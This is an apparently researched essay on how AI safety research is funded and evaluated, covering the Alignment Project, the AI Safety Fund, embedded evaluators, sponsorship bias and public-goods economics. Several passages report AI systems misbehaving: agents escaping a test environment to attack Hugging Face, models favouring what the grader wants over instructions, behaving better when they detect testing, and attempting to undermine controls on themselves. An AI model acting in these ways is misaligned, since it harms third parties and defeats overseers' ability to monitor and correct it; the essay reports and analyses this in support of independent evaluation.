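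*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute scored short first applications on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and kept 101. Each of those teams then spent a few weeks improving its proposal with one of the institute's researchers, known as a research sponsor. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals and a board made the final decisions, awarding grants to about one applicant in 13. The research sponsors had no seat on the assessment panel, because they might have favoured the teams they had coached.

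OpenAI says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" of selection and only pays for more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this. First applications closed in September 2025 and full ones were due in October, months before OpenAI's gift became public. Unless OpenAI was privately involved much earlier, it can't have had much influence on the shortlist.

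The same argument doesn't apply to Anthropic and AWS, which had joined before applications opened. UK AISI's *How to apply* allows each funder to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". Neither the institute nor the companies have said publicly whether any company used this right. One criterion is how well a project fits the needs of industry or regulators, which could favour work that companies already want.

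The fund is also only partly pooled. Some backers pay for particular projects through their own programmes. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two projects by its researchers would get their Alignment Project money from a Canadian programme. Instead of a grant, commercial applicants may get venture capital in exchange for shares. When a backer pays for a particular project, it knows whose work it is funding, and the researchers know which backer they might displease.

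The grants themselves are more reassuring. One went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, which is building a system that proposes hypotheses and checks them but has as little drive to act as possible. AI companies are mostly selling the opposite, agents that act on a user's behalf. Another pays economists at Yale and MIT to study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems in line. These don't look like projects that a product team would have ordered. (Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, as does Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee. The institute says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, and the advisers' stated job is to guide the fund's direction.)

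### Who owns the results, and who may publish them

Recipients own what they produce, but they must give the programme a permanent, free licence to use it. Under DSIT's standard agreement for grants that the British government pays for, the department may support other projects by publishing the work, letting others use it, or selling products based on it. A company could therefore get the results of research it helped to fund, but so could its rivals. The licence also makes it harder for a team or a later buyer to suppress an awkward result that the department wants to publish.

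The rules on publishing are weaker. When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, UK AISI replied in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that restrictions would depend on the type of project and on who paid. For example, venture-backed projects might have to protect commercial information. That is understandable for a start-up, but it means the programme promised applicants no general right to publish. Government-funded teams have another reason for caution, since the department can end a grant for any reason with 30 working days' notice.

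In February the institute promised to open a second round that summer, but it didn't. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the fund's website, said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The website gave no reason. Geoffrey Irving's move to Resolution may have contributed, but that is a guess. The fund has therefore not yet had to ask companies for more money after publishing results they disliked, which would be a much better test of its independence.

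### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund is smaller and closer to the companies. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in October 2023 with philanthropic partners, including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. It has raised a little over $10 million. OpenAI's one gift to the Alignment Project was $7.5 million, nearly three-quarters of that amount.

The Meridian Institute, an outside non-profit, originally ran the fund and awarded the first round of grants in 2024. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. *AI Safety Fund*, from the Frontier Model Forum, says that the Forum, the companies' own association, has run the fund directly since then. The second round of grants followed in December 2025, about a year after the calls for proposals went out, with 11 winners chosen from more than 100 proposals.

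No evidence has emerged that the companies have used this control to get more favourable results. One of the fund's earlier projects, a test of practical virology knowledge described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, produced an alarming result. SecureBio and its partners found that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions matched to the experts' own specialities. OpenAI was one of the fund's backers, but Meridian was still in charge when the researchers finished the test, so the result is not evidence about the present arrangement.

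The forum plans to spend its remaining money on narrow projects that tackle urgent bottlenecks. It can't have more than a few million dollars left after a second round of grants worth more than $5 million. The latest grants it lists are from December 2025.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators into the company and give them access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release.

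Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the finished model is too late. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with the model that will replace it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations and has since got some of that work, so it isn't neutral. But the Hugging Face attack supports its case, because the agents escaped during an internal evaluation, so a test of the finished product could not have caught them.

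Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a partner, but it would still have something to lose from writing a harsh report.

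In mid-October Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also sets a standard for independence, under which evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part fairly well, since its policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations. No evaluator can meet the operational part completely, because they all depend on the company for access.

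OpenAI's version has been slower and narrower. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, evaluators learn much less from staff who are afraid to talk to them.

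On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish. Transluce will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for attempts by models to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

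Apollo has been open about its terms. It can examine only agreed claims, models and periods, and speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports, citing TechCrunch. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it makes the company look bad. Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but because OpenAI can limit the evidence published with them, readers may be unable to tell who is right if Apollo reports a serious fault and OpenAI denies it.

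Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, because evaluators who need permission to talk to most staff and can't read their messages don't have an employee's access.

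### Drug trials and their sponsors

None of this proves that company support changes what researchers find. Medicine has far better data on that question. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review for Cochrane, a network known for strict reviews of medical evidence. The review covered 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding.

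Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37, from 25 of the papers). At that ratio, if 60 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 of 100 company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers).

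Careless methods don't seem to explain this. The company-funded studies did about as well on the usual quality checks, and better on blinding (hiding who gets which treatment). A company can get a flattering answer from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak rival or the wrong dose of a good one. It can also leave failures unreported. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues reported on 74 antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator, which had judged 38 of them positive. Journals published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 never appeared, and 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive.

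Lundh's comparison has a weakness, because nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. Companies may run more trials of drugs that are likely to work. But that would not easily explain the missing antidepressant trials.

How much of this applies to AI safety depends on the research. It applies most closely to evaluations of a company's own model, where the company could steer evaluators towards a version that behaves well or withhold the evidence for a bad result. An outsider can rerun a test on a released chatbot for a few hundred dollars, whereas repeating a drug trial can cost millions. But outsiders can't repeat a test on an unreleased model unless the company agrees.

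The drug figures barely apply to a mathematician working on proofs for the Alignment Project, who has no product to evaluate. The direction of the bias is also less predictable in AI research, because an AI company may gain from a finding that its model is frighteningly capable, whereas a drug company never wants a finding that its pill is dangerous. The figure of 1.27 is a good reason to expect some bias in AI evaluations, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

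### Technology money among AI academics

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares the way big technology companies fund universities with the tobacco industry's old tactics. They searched for the funding sources of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found enough information on 149. Of these, 77 (52 per cent) had received money directly from a large technology company. The share rose to 84 per cent when they counted financial ties at any stage of a career. Of the 33 professors who had written about AI ethics and whose funding they could trace, 32 had such a tie.

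These figures measure how common company money is, but the researchers didn't compare the papers of funded and unfunded professors, so we can't tell whether the money changed anyone's findings. The sample also covers four rich universities close to the industry, and the 118 professors with unknown funding may well have received less company money. If none of them took any, the funded share would fall from 52 to 29 per cent.

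The study's most useful lesson for AI safety is about choosing reviewers. A fund that excluded everyone with a past tie to a technology company would have very few experts left. The Alignment Project's advisory board includes Kolter and a scientist from Google DeepMind, and it would be hard to find an equally good board without such people. The bigger risk is probably that researchers pick topics their likely funders care about, which nobody could detect by checking their papers for errors.

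### What the companies offer besides money

Company money pays for work that might not happen otherwise. OpenAI's £5.6 million is enough to fund about 12 of the Alignment Project's 60 projects at the average grant size. OpenAI argues that outsiders should explore theories and methods that don't fit any company's plans, in case today's methods stop working.

But money is the least convincing reason to work with the companies. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than 20 times OpenAI's gift, and a government could replace the gift without much trouble. (Philanthropists have their own financial ties to the industry.)

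Access to a company's models and staff is harder to replace. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier joint study with OpenAI, which found that during reinforcement learning models can increasingly favour what the grader wants over the user's instructions or the stated wishes of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo couldn't have studied this from outside, and the result doesn't flatter OpenAI. Company staff also know which faults turn up in practice, so they can stop academics from spending two years on a problem that no longer exists.

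It makes sense to get access from companies and, where possible, money from elsewhere. METR's arrangement comes close to this. Accenture gets both access and money from Anthropic, so its clients and the public have more reason to ask who checked its conclusions.

### Which safeguards work?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but a poor one on its own. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. A note in a paper that a company paid for it could fail in the same way.

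Pooling money and letting outsiders choose the projects has worked better, at least in one case. Since 1980 the American environmental regulator and the motor industry have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution. Scientific committees choose its research. In the 1990s industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the institute commissioned an independent team to reanalyse the data. In 2000 the team confirmed the link, so carmakers had helped pay for a finding that supported stricter rules on their own products.

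The institute's success is only one case, but it suggests what other programmes could copy. The institute has a large public funder alongside the companies, so no carmaker can close it by leaving. The Alignment Project has a similar mix of funders. The AI Safety Fund had no large public funder, only outside selection of projects, and it lost that when Meridian closed. Blind pooling would go further by hiding from each backer which projects its money supports. The Alignment Project could do this for its ordinary grants, but not for venture capital, because investors need to know what they own.

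A guaranteed right to publish matters because companies commonly ask for a say over what is published. Benjamin Kasenda and colleagues read the plans for 647 company-funded medical trials and found publication agreements in 456. Of these, 393 allowed the company to review the manuscript or object to it. In AI safety, a short review to remove dangerous details, such as instructions for a cyberattack, is reasonable. But it needs a deadline and someone other than the company to settle disputes, or the company can use it to block publication.

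Such a right does little good if researchers quietly drop the unwelcome questions themselves. Medical researchers guard against this through registration, which means stating publicly, before a trial starts, what it will measure. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials on heart disease that an American government institute had funded. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before registration became usual in 2000 reported a benefit, compared with only two of the 25 published afterwards. Other things also changed over those years, so registration may not account for all of this very large drop.

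Apollo has done something similar at OpenAI. Before starting, it published the four questions it would examine: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers can therefore check whether the final report answers all four. OpenAI has also agreed that Apollo may explain publicly what limited its work.

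## Is AI safety a public good that markets undersupply?

AI safety is partly a public good that markets undersupply. Preventing AI disasters is a public good in the economist's sense, because everyone benefits whether or not they helped to pay, and companies left to themselves will spend too little on it. Safety knowledge and tools are more mixed, because an owner can keep them secret or charge for them. Companies also have reason to fund research that pleases customers or reduces their own legal risk. The case for outside funding is therefore strongest for research that protects people who aren't customers, and for ways to check companies' claims.

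### Knowledge, tools and the absence of disaster

A good is rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others, as with a grain of rice. It is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, as a landowner can with a fence and the law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, a public good is neither rivalrous nor excludable, and the usual example is national defence. A film in a cinema is excludable but not rivalrous, which makes it a club good.

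An externality is an effect on someone who took no part in a transaction. Pollution is the standard harmful example. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they were taking a test that had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so the damage was an externality of OpenAI's research. Public goods create helpful externalities, because people benefit without paying for them.

People use "AI safety" for at least three things, and these differ on both counts.

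| | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner keep people out? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge, such as a training method | No | Yes, with secrecy or a patent, but hardly at all after free publication |
| Safety tools, such as a monitoring service | Not the software, but the processors and experts it needs | Yes, with a password, a licence or a price |
| The absence of an AI disaster | No | No |

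Stanford researchers invented direct preference optimization, and they could still use it just as well after Meta used it to train Llama 3. They chose to publish the method, but with a patent they could have required Meta to ask for permission. If a company had found the method first, it could have kept it secret, and its rivals might have spent years without it.

Access to tools is even easier to restrict, and the time of the people who operate them is rivalrous. Apollo's six researchers at OpenAI can't spend the same day at Anthropic. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues therefore distinguish the tools from the final good they help produce, a world with safe AI, which can be public even when the tools are not.

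Preventing an AI disaster protects people whether or not they helped pay for it. If one country funds research that stops a runaway AI system from shutting down hospital computers around the world, it can't exclude countries that didn't contribute from that protection. Many smaller safety benefits are private, though. When a hospital buys a more reliable diagnostic system, only its own patients get better diagnoses.

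Nobody can opt out of a public good. Someone who would accept more danger for faster medical progress faces the same risk as a neighbour who would accept none. Some of the disagreement about how much safety to fund is therefore about preferences, and better research won't settle that part.

### A method that nobody will pay for

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new way to detect scheming in AI models would cost 100 to develop and be worth 30 to each of five companies and 200 to the public. The total benefit would be 5 × 30 + 200 = 350, so somebody should develop it, but a company that paid for it alone would lose 70.

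The companies could share the cost, but they would face the free-rider problem, because each would prefer to let the others pay. If all five join, each pays 20 and comes out 10 ahead. If one stays out, the other four pay 25 each and come out only 5 ahead, while the one that paid nothing gains 30. If two stay out, the remaining three would have to pay about 33 each for something worth 30 to them, and the deal collapses.

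Five companies can probably still reach a deal, because each can see who hasn't joined. The companies behind the AI Safety Fund did something similar on a small scale. The more serious problem is that the companies count only their own benefit, which is 150. If the method cost 200, they would turn it down even if they cooperated perfectly, and the public would lose something worth 350.

Most research isn't all or nothing, so funders also need to know when to stop. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out the condition for the right amount of a public good:

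*MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC*

MB is a person's marginal benefit, the value to them of one more unit, and MC is the marginal cost of that unit. For an ordinary good such as bread, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit. For a public good, everybody uses the same unit, so their benefits add up. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* derive the condition for Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. If an extra square metre costs £10 a month and is worth £6 to him and £5 to her, they should rent the larger flat, even though neither would pay the £10 alone.

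Now suppose that researchers can improve the scheming detector in stages, each costing another 100 and adding less than the one before.

| Stage | Worth to each company | Worth to all five | Worth to the public | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| Second | 15 | 75 | 105 | 180 |
| Third | 5 | 25 | 55 | 80 |

A single company would not pay for any of these stages, and the five companies together would pay for only the first. Society should pay for the first two, but not the third, because it costs more than everyone combined gains from it. Even a good that markets undersupply can therefore be overfunded.

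In practice nobody knows how much the public would benefit from more safety research. People who expect to pay according to their benefit have a reason to understate it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and researchers who want a grant have a reason to exaggerate the public benefit. Safety spending is small compared with the hundreds of billions going into capability, but this doesn't prove undersupply because it doesn't show what another million dollars of safety research would achieve.

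Patents are one way to get the market to supply the method. If one company develops the first stage and charges the other four 25 each, it recovers the whole 100 and gets its own use for free. But a university laboratory that values the method at 10 has to go without it, although letting the laboratory use it would cost nothing. That loss is the main economic argument for open licences. Patents also don't make companies take the public's 200 into account, since nobody can charge the public for a disaster that didn't happen.

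### Whose effort counts

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries have to contribute, from goods that one country can supply alone to goods that need every country (Anomaly, 2009, reviewing Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*). AI safety includes tasks from each of his three main classes.

| Supply depends on | Example outside AI | AI safety tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Finding a proof technique, or a reliable way to read a model's aims |
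| The weakest participant | Eradicating polio | Guarding dangerous models against theft, keeping agents inside their test environments |
| The sum of efforts | Slowing climate change | Finding flaws in models, reporting incidents |

For a best-effort task, one success is enough if the team shares it. It makes sense to give a few strong teams a lot of money, as Coefficient Giving did with its $160 million for Resolution, and to back several different approaches because nobody knows which will work. Such goods can still be undersupplied, because each country that could pay would prefer that another country did.

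Extra money for the best laboratory does almost nothing for a weakest-link task. If five companies each hold a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, a thief needs to steal only the least secure one. The Hugging Face attack likewise required only one company's faulty test environment. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that every country where people develop or use AI needs basic safety skills and monitoring. That will be hard to achieve, because the participants who most need to improve may be the least interested in doing so.

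Searching for flaws depends on the sum of efforts, since each extra tester may find something the others missed. Blomquist and colleagues also put shared standards for safety tests in this class. Barrett puts standards in a separate class, "coordination", where the main difficulty is getting enough countries to adopt the same one. After that, enforcement is usually easy because a country gains little by leaving a standard that everybody else uses. Barrett's class seems to fit test formats better, but it doesn't seem to fit a rule about when to stop training a dangerous model, because a company could gain a lot by breaking it.

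Barrett compares two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol cut the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly by threatening trade sanctions against countries that stayed out. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set binding limits for only 38 rich countries and none for more than 150 others. Anomaly adds that the ozone chemicals had cheap substitutes, whereas clean energy was expensive. Cost probably matters for AI safety too. A best-effort discovery that makes safety cheaper would also help with weakest-link tasks, because careless companies are more likely to adopt a cheap precaution.

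### Four versions of the argument

In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Wulfsohn (2016) applied Barrett's classes to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He assumed that governments would lead its development. Technical safety would then be a best-effort good, like asteroid defence, and some country would probably make a serious attempt at it unless countries were racing each other. He worried more about "mutual restraint", Barrett's class of goods that depend on countries not doing something, in this case not seizing the benefits of superintelligence for themselves.

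A large country might gain enough from preventing a disaster to pay for the research by itself. In the invented example, the country would gain 200 and a company only 30. But companies lead the field, so his optimism about technical safety doesn't apply.

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and other scientists met in Venice in September 2024 for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argues that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good. That reasoning is incomplete, because an oil field can cross a border and its oil is still a private good. The absence of disaster is a public good because nobody can exclude anyone from it.

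The scientists wanted governments, philanthropists and companies to set up international funds for safety and verification research, and to increase them to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development. If 5 per cent counts as significant, every $200 billion of such spending would bring $10 billion for safety, more than five times the amount projected for 2026 in Manifund's table. Part of the money would pay for ways to check a developer's safety claims without seeing its secrets, which governments might eventually use to check each other. These methods are a particularly good candidate for public money because no single company or country would capture most of the benefit of a treaty that its rivals can trust.

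Blomquist and colleagues compared the Venice statement with three other documents from 2024 and found that each used the term "public good" for something different. The Venice scientists applied it to safety measures and ways to verify them, a declaration signed in New York to scientific knowledge, and a Chinese report released in Shanghai to the ability to govern AI. A United Nations advisory body applied it to all of these and to infrastructure. Anomaly made a similar complaint about Barrett, who had counted human rights and bans on genetic enhancement as global public goods. The economic argument for funding public goods does not apply to things that benefit the public without being public goods.

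Blomquist and colleagues also warn that the label could do harm. If safety is everybody's responsibility, the few companies that create most of the danger may find it easier to avoid their own. Companies might do less research if they had to pay for it and then give away the results. Poorer countries might see safety rules as a way to hold back their development. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival.

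The fourth version came after the Hugging Face attack. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* describes the science of making AI reliable as a "collective good" that the market won't supply fast enough, because AI companies are competing and the research is difficult. The advocacy group wants Congress to pay for more of this research, starting with the Reliable AI Research Act.

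Competition is a good reason to expect markets to undersupply AI safety research, because a company that diverts staff to safety may fall behind while its rivals share the benefit. Difficulty is a weaker reason, since hard research is expensive for everybody, including governments, and companies do plenty of it when they expect to profit.

The attack supports only part of the argument. It showed that one company's mistake can hurt another that had no say in it. But OpenAI already had the money and good reasons to keep its agents inside their test environment, and a grant for basic science would not have prevented the mistake that let Anthropic's models reach the internet.

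### What customers already pay for

Customers pay for AI that follows instructions, gets facts right and doesn't embarrass them. A bank won't buy a chatbot that a stranger can talk into revealing account details. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to study accuracy, training on human feedback and resistance to common attacks, and they do a lot of this research. A donor who funds more of it helps companies improve their products.

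Customers have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Someone who uses an AI agent to write code gains almost nothing from a test of whether the model would help a terrorist, and may resent a safety filter that blocks a harmless chemistry question. Customers also can't pay for protection against faults they can't see. A model that schemes successfully looks like a helpful one, so a company that removes the scheming may have no visible improvement to advertise.

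Customers sometimes want a harmful feature. A lonely user may prefer a chatbot that flatters them and keeps them talking, and the company earns more if they stay. Outside research on flattery and dependence is therefore unlikely to duplicate much work that companies would have done anyway.

### What liability can fix

If courts make companies pay for the harm their models cause, some of the public's benefit from safety research becomes a benefit to the companies too. Suppose the public's benefit of 200 in the example consists entirely of avoided harm, and each of the five companies would be liable for an equal share of that harm. The scheming detector is then worth 70 to each company, the original 30 plus 40 in damages the company avoids. If the detector cost 60, any of them would develop it alone, whereas without liability none would.

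But the detector costs 100, so each company would still rather wait for another to develop it. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but not to help their rivals learn. It therefore works better for precautions a company takes with its own models, such as tighter security or more careful testing, than for basic research that everybody could use.

Liability also works best when the victim knows who caused the harm. Hugging Face knew because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had played a part in the attack. A voter who believed a false story is unlikely to be able to trace it to a particular model and prove the harm it did. If only one victim in four can win a case, a company facing ordinary damages will take into account only about a quarter of the harm it causes.

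Liability also can't fully cover the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns. If a disaster did $10 trillion of damage, a company worth $1 trillion would pay for at most a tenth of it. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore not enough, but compulsory insurance or a levy could collect some of the money in advance.

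Companies, unlike independent researchers, already have reason to avoid research that could be used against them in court. Stricter liability could therefore lead to safer products but less public knowledge about them.

### Does outside money replace company money?

The most awkward objection for donors is crowding out, where outside money replaces spending that companies would have done anyway. In theory, a company spends on safety until another dollar there brings in no more than a dollar spent on capability. Suppose it plans to spend 50 on defences against jailbreaks. If a foundation pays a university 20 to develop and publish defences as good as those the company would have got for 20, the company can cut its budget to 30. Total spending on defences is still 50, and the company has 20 more for capability.

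A slower version of this effect works through public alarm. Visible failures frighten companies and politicians into doing more about safety. As failures become rarer, people relax and the effort falls again. A donor who pays to prevent embarrassing failures may therefore delay action by companies and governments.

Events after the Hugging Face attack fit the first half of this account. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that members of Congress introduced new bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, and that Ted Lieu, one of the act's two sponsors, presented it as a response to such incidents. By November OpenAI had agreed to let four outside groups examine its models and tests. It is too early to know whether these efforts will fade if the next year is quiet.

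Some people go further and argue that small failures are useful, so donors shouldn't pay to prevent them. This is a dangerous way to decide what to fund. The people harmed haven't consented, and nobody can guarantee that a small failure will stay small. Failures also prompt a correction only when people notice them, so they would give no timely warning about a model that hides its aims until it can do serious damage.

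Nobody can say how much crowding out occurs in AI safety, because companies don't publish their safety budgets. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to medicine, where grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) led to more patents without driving out private investment. In 2019, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues linked each extra $10 million of NIH money to two to three additional private patents. Companies apparently used the public research as a starting point for their own. But patents measure inventions, not spending, and a drug company can sell what it invents. It is less clear what a company could sell based on some safety results, such as a proof about scheming.

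Some outside research makes companies spend more, as Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis systems probably did. Exposing a fault gives a company a reason to pay for the repair, which it would not need to do if an outsider fixed the fault for free. Crowding out is therefore a much weaker objection to independent testing than to free product improvements.

The objection is strongest for work that a company would soon do anyway, such as training a model to refuse ordinary harmful requests or blocking a well-known attack. It hardly applies to research on proofs, on verification between rival countries, or on harm to people who aren't customers, because companies plan to spend little on these areas. In the invented example, a donor who pays 100 for the scheming detector might only replace money that the five companies would have pooled. If the detector cost 200, the donor wouldn't replace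 any company money, because the detector is worth only 150 to all five companies together.

Even where a company would have done the same research, it might have kept the results to itself. If a foundation pays a university to develop a defence that one company already has in secret, the money adds nothing to that company's safety, but the other four can now use the defence. For a weakest-link task, spreading a known defence could be worth more than a new discovery.

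## Should safety tools be free for all to use, or owned?

Most safety tools should be free to use, inspect and change, especially test software, interpretability tools and anything that taxpayers have funded. Test questions and filters are harder cases, because a test loses much of its value once models have trained on its questions, and a filter is easier to beat when attackers can practise on their own copy. Free tools also need maintenance for years after release, and funders often forget to pay for it.

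### What can be open or owned

Software is usually defined as open if anyone may use it for any purpose, study how it works, change it and share it. The Open Source Initiative now applies the same four tests to whole AI systems (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026, *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*). Safety research produces several things that can be open or owned.

| Item | What people get if it is open | How an owner can restrict it |
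|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The method and the results | By not publishing, or by leaving out details |
| Test software | Code that gives a model tasks and scores its answers | By keeping the code secret or selling it as a service |
| Test questions | The tasks and the right answers | By keeping them on private computers |
| Filter model | A small model that spots harmful requests or answers | By offering it only through a paid service |
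| Interpretability tool | Code, and often trained components, for examining a model's internals | By keeping either the tool or the model private |
| Patent | Permission to use an invention | By charging for a licence or refusing one |

One result can fall into several rows. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017 and also patented it, though it has apparently never charged anyone for using it. Secrecy probably matters more than patents in this field, because a patent requires the owner to describe the invention publicly, and American software patents have been harder to defend since a 2014 Supreme Court ruling.

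Some owners also advertise a system as open but withhold parts that people need in order to check or reuse it. Smith and colleagues discuss this practice, known as "open-washing". If a company released a filter without its training data, for example, a hospital could run the filter for free but would struggle to find out why it kept blocking harmless messages in African American English.

### Open tools and open models

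A person can favour open safety tools and oppose open AI models without contradicting themselves. A free program that tests whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent doesn't need to contain the recipe, but a powerful model might be able to work it out. Once the model's developer publishes its parameters, anyone can train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies.

The Columbia Convening, which Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024 with more than 45 specialists, supported openness in both AI models and safety tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out its conclusions and notes that developers mix open and closed parts. For example, Mistral's moderation service is closed, but developers can use it to check the output of open models. PAPILLON, an open tool, uses a model on the user's own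 computer to rewrite requests without the private details before sending them to a closed chatbot.

Part of their argument comes from computer security. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote in 2024 that security specialists generally think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often get hold of the tools anyway. That is decent support for open safety tools. It is weaker support for open models, because a program that scans a network for holes does one job, whereas a model can do thousands, including some that its developer never tested. (Several of the report's authors work for companies that publish or host open models, among them Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face.)

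The distinction between tools and models is not always clear. A filter is itself a narrow model, and criminals can use a program that writes jailbreaks as easily as testers can. Smith and colleagues recommend looking at marginal risk, the harm that openness makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed products and older technology. Another jailbreak program of a familiar kind adds very little risk, but the first free tool to automate a difficult step in making a pathogen could add a lot, even if its author meant it as a test.

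### Three free tools in use

The British AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, in May 2024. A test in Inspect consists of a set of tasks, a procedure the model follows to attempt them, and a way to score the result. For a hacking test, Inspect can start a sealed-off virtual computer, let the model type commands, and check whether the model found a hidden string of text. A tester can run the same test on another company's model by changing a setting. British taxpayers pay for the core development, and outsiders contribute tests. METR has replaced its own test software with Inspect.

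Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing AI models, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction in plain English, such as "see whether the model will hide a mistake from its boss". An AI model called the auditor invents a situation, plays the other people in it, and talks to the model under test. It can go back and try a different approach if the first doesn't work. Another AI model, the judge, reads the conversations and scores them for deception, flattery and similar faults. Anthropic paid for Petri's development and built it on top of Inspect. The British institute used an early version when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

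In Anthropic's own trial of Petri on 14 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Because the code is free, anyone suspicious that Anthropic's test puts its own model near the top can rewrite the instructions, use another company's model as the judge, and see whether the ranking changes.

The third tool, Osprey, comes from ROOST, a non-profit that started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years. Its backers include Discord, Google, OpenAI, Roblox and several foundations. Discord built Osprey for its own chat service and gave it away through ROOST. The social network Bluesky also uses it. A website feeds Osprey a stream of events, such as new accounts and messages. Staff write rules, for example to flag any account less than a day old that sends the same link to 50 people, and investigators can search past events for patterns. Osprey is only marginally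 an AI safety tool, because it doesn't test AI models, but it can help a small website deal with large numbers of AI-run accounts.

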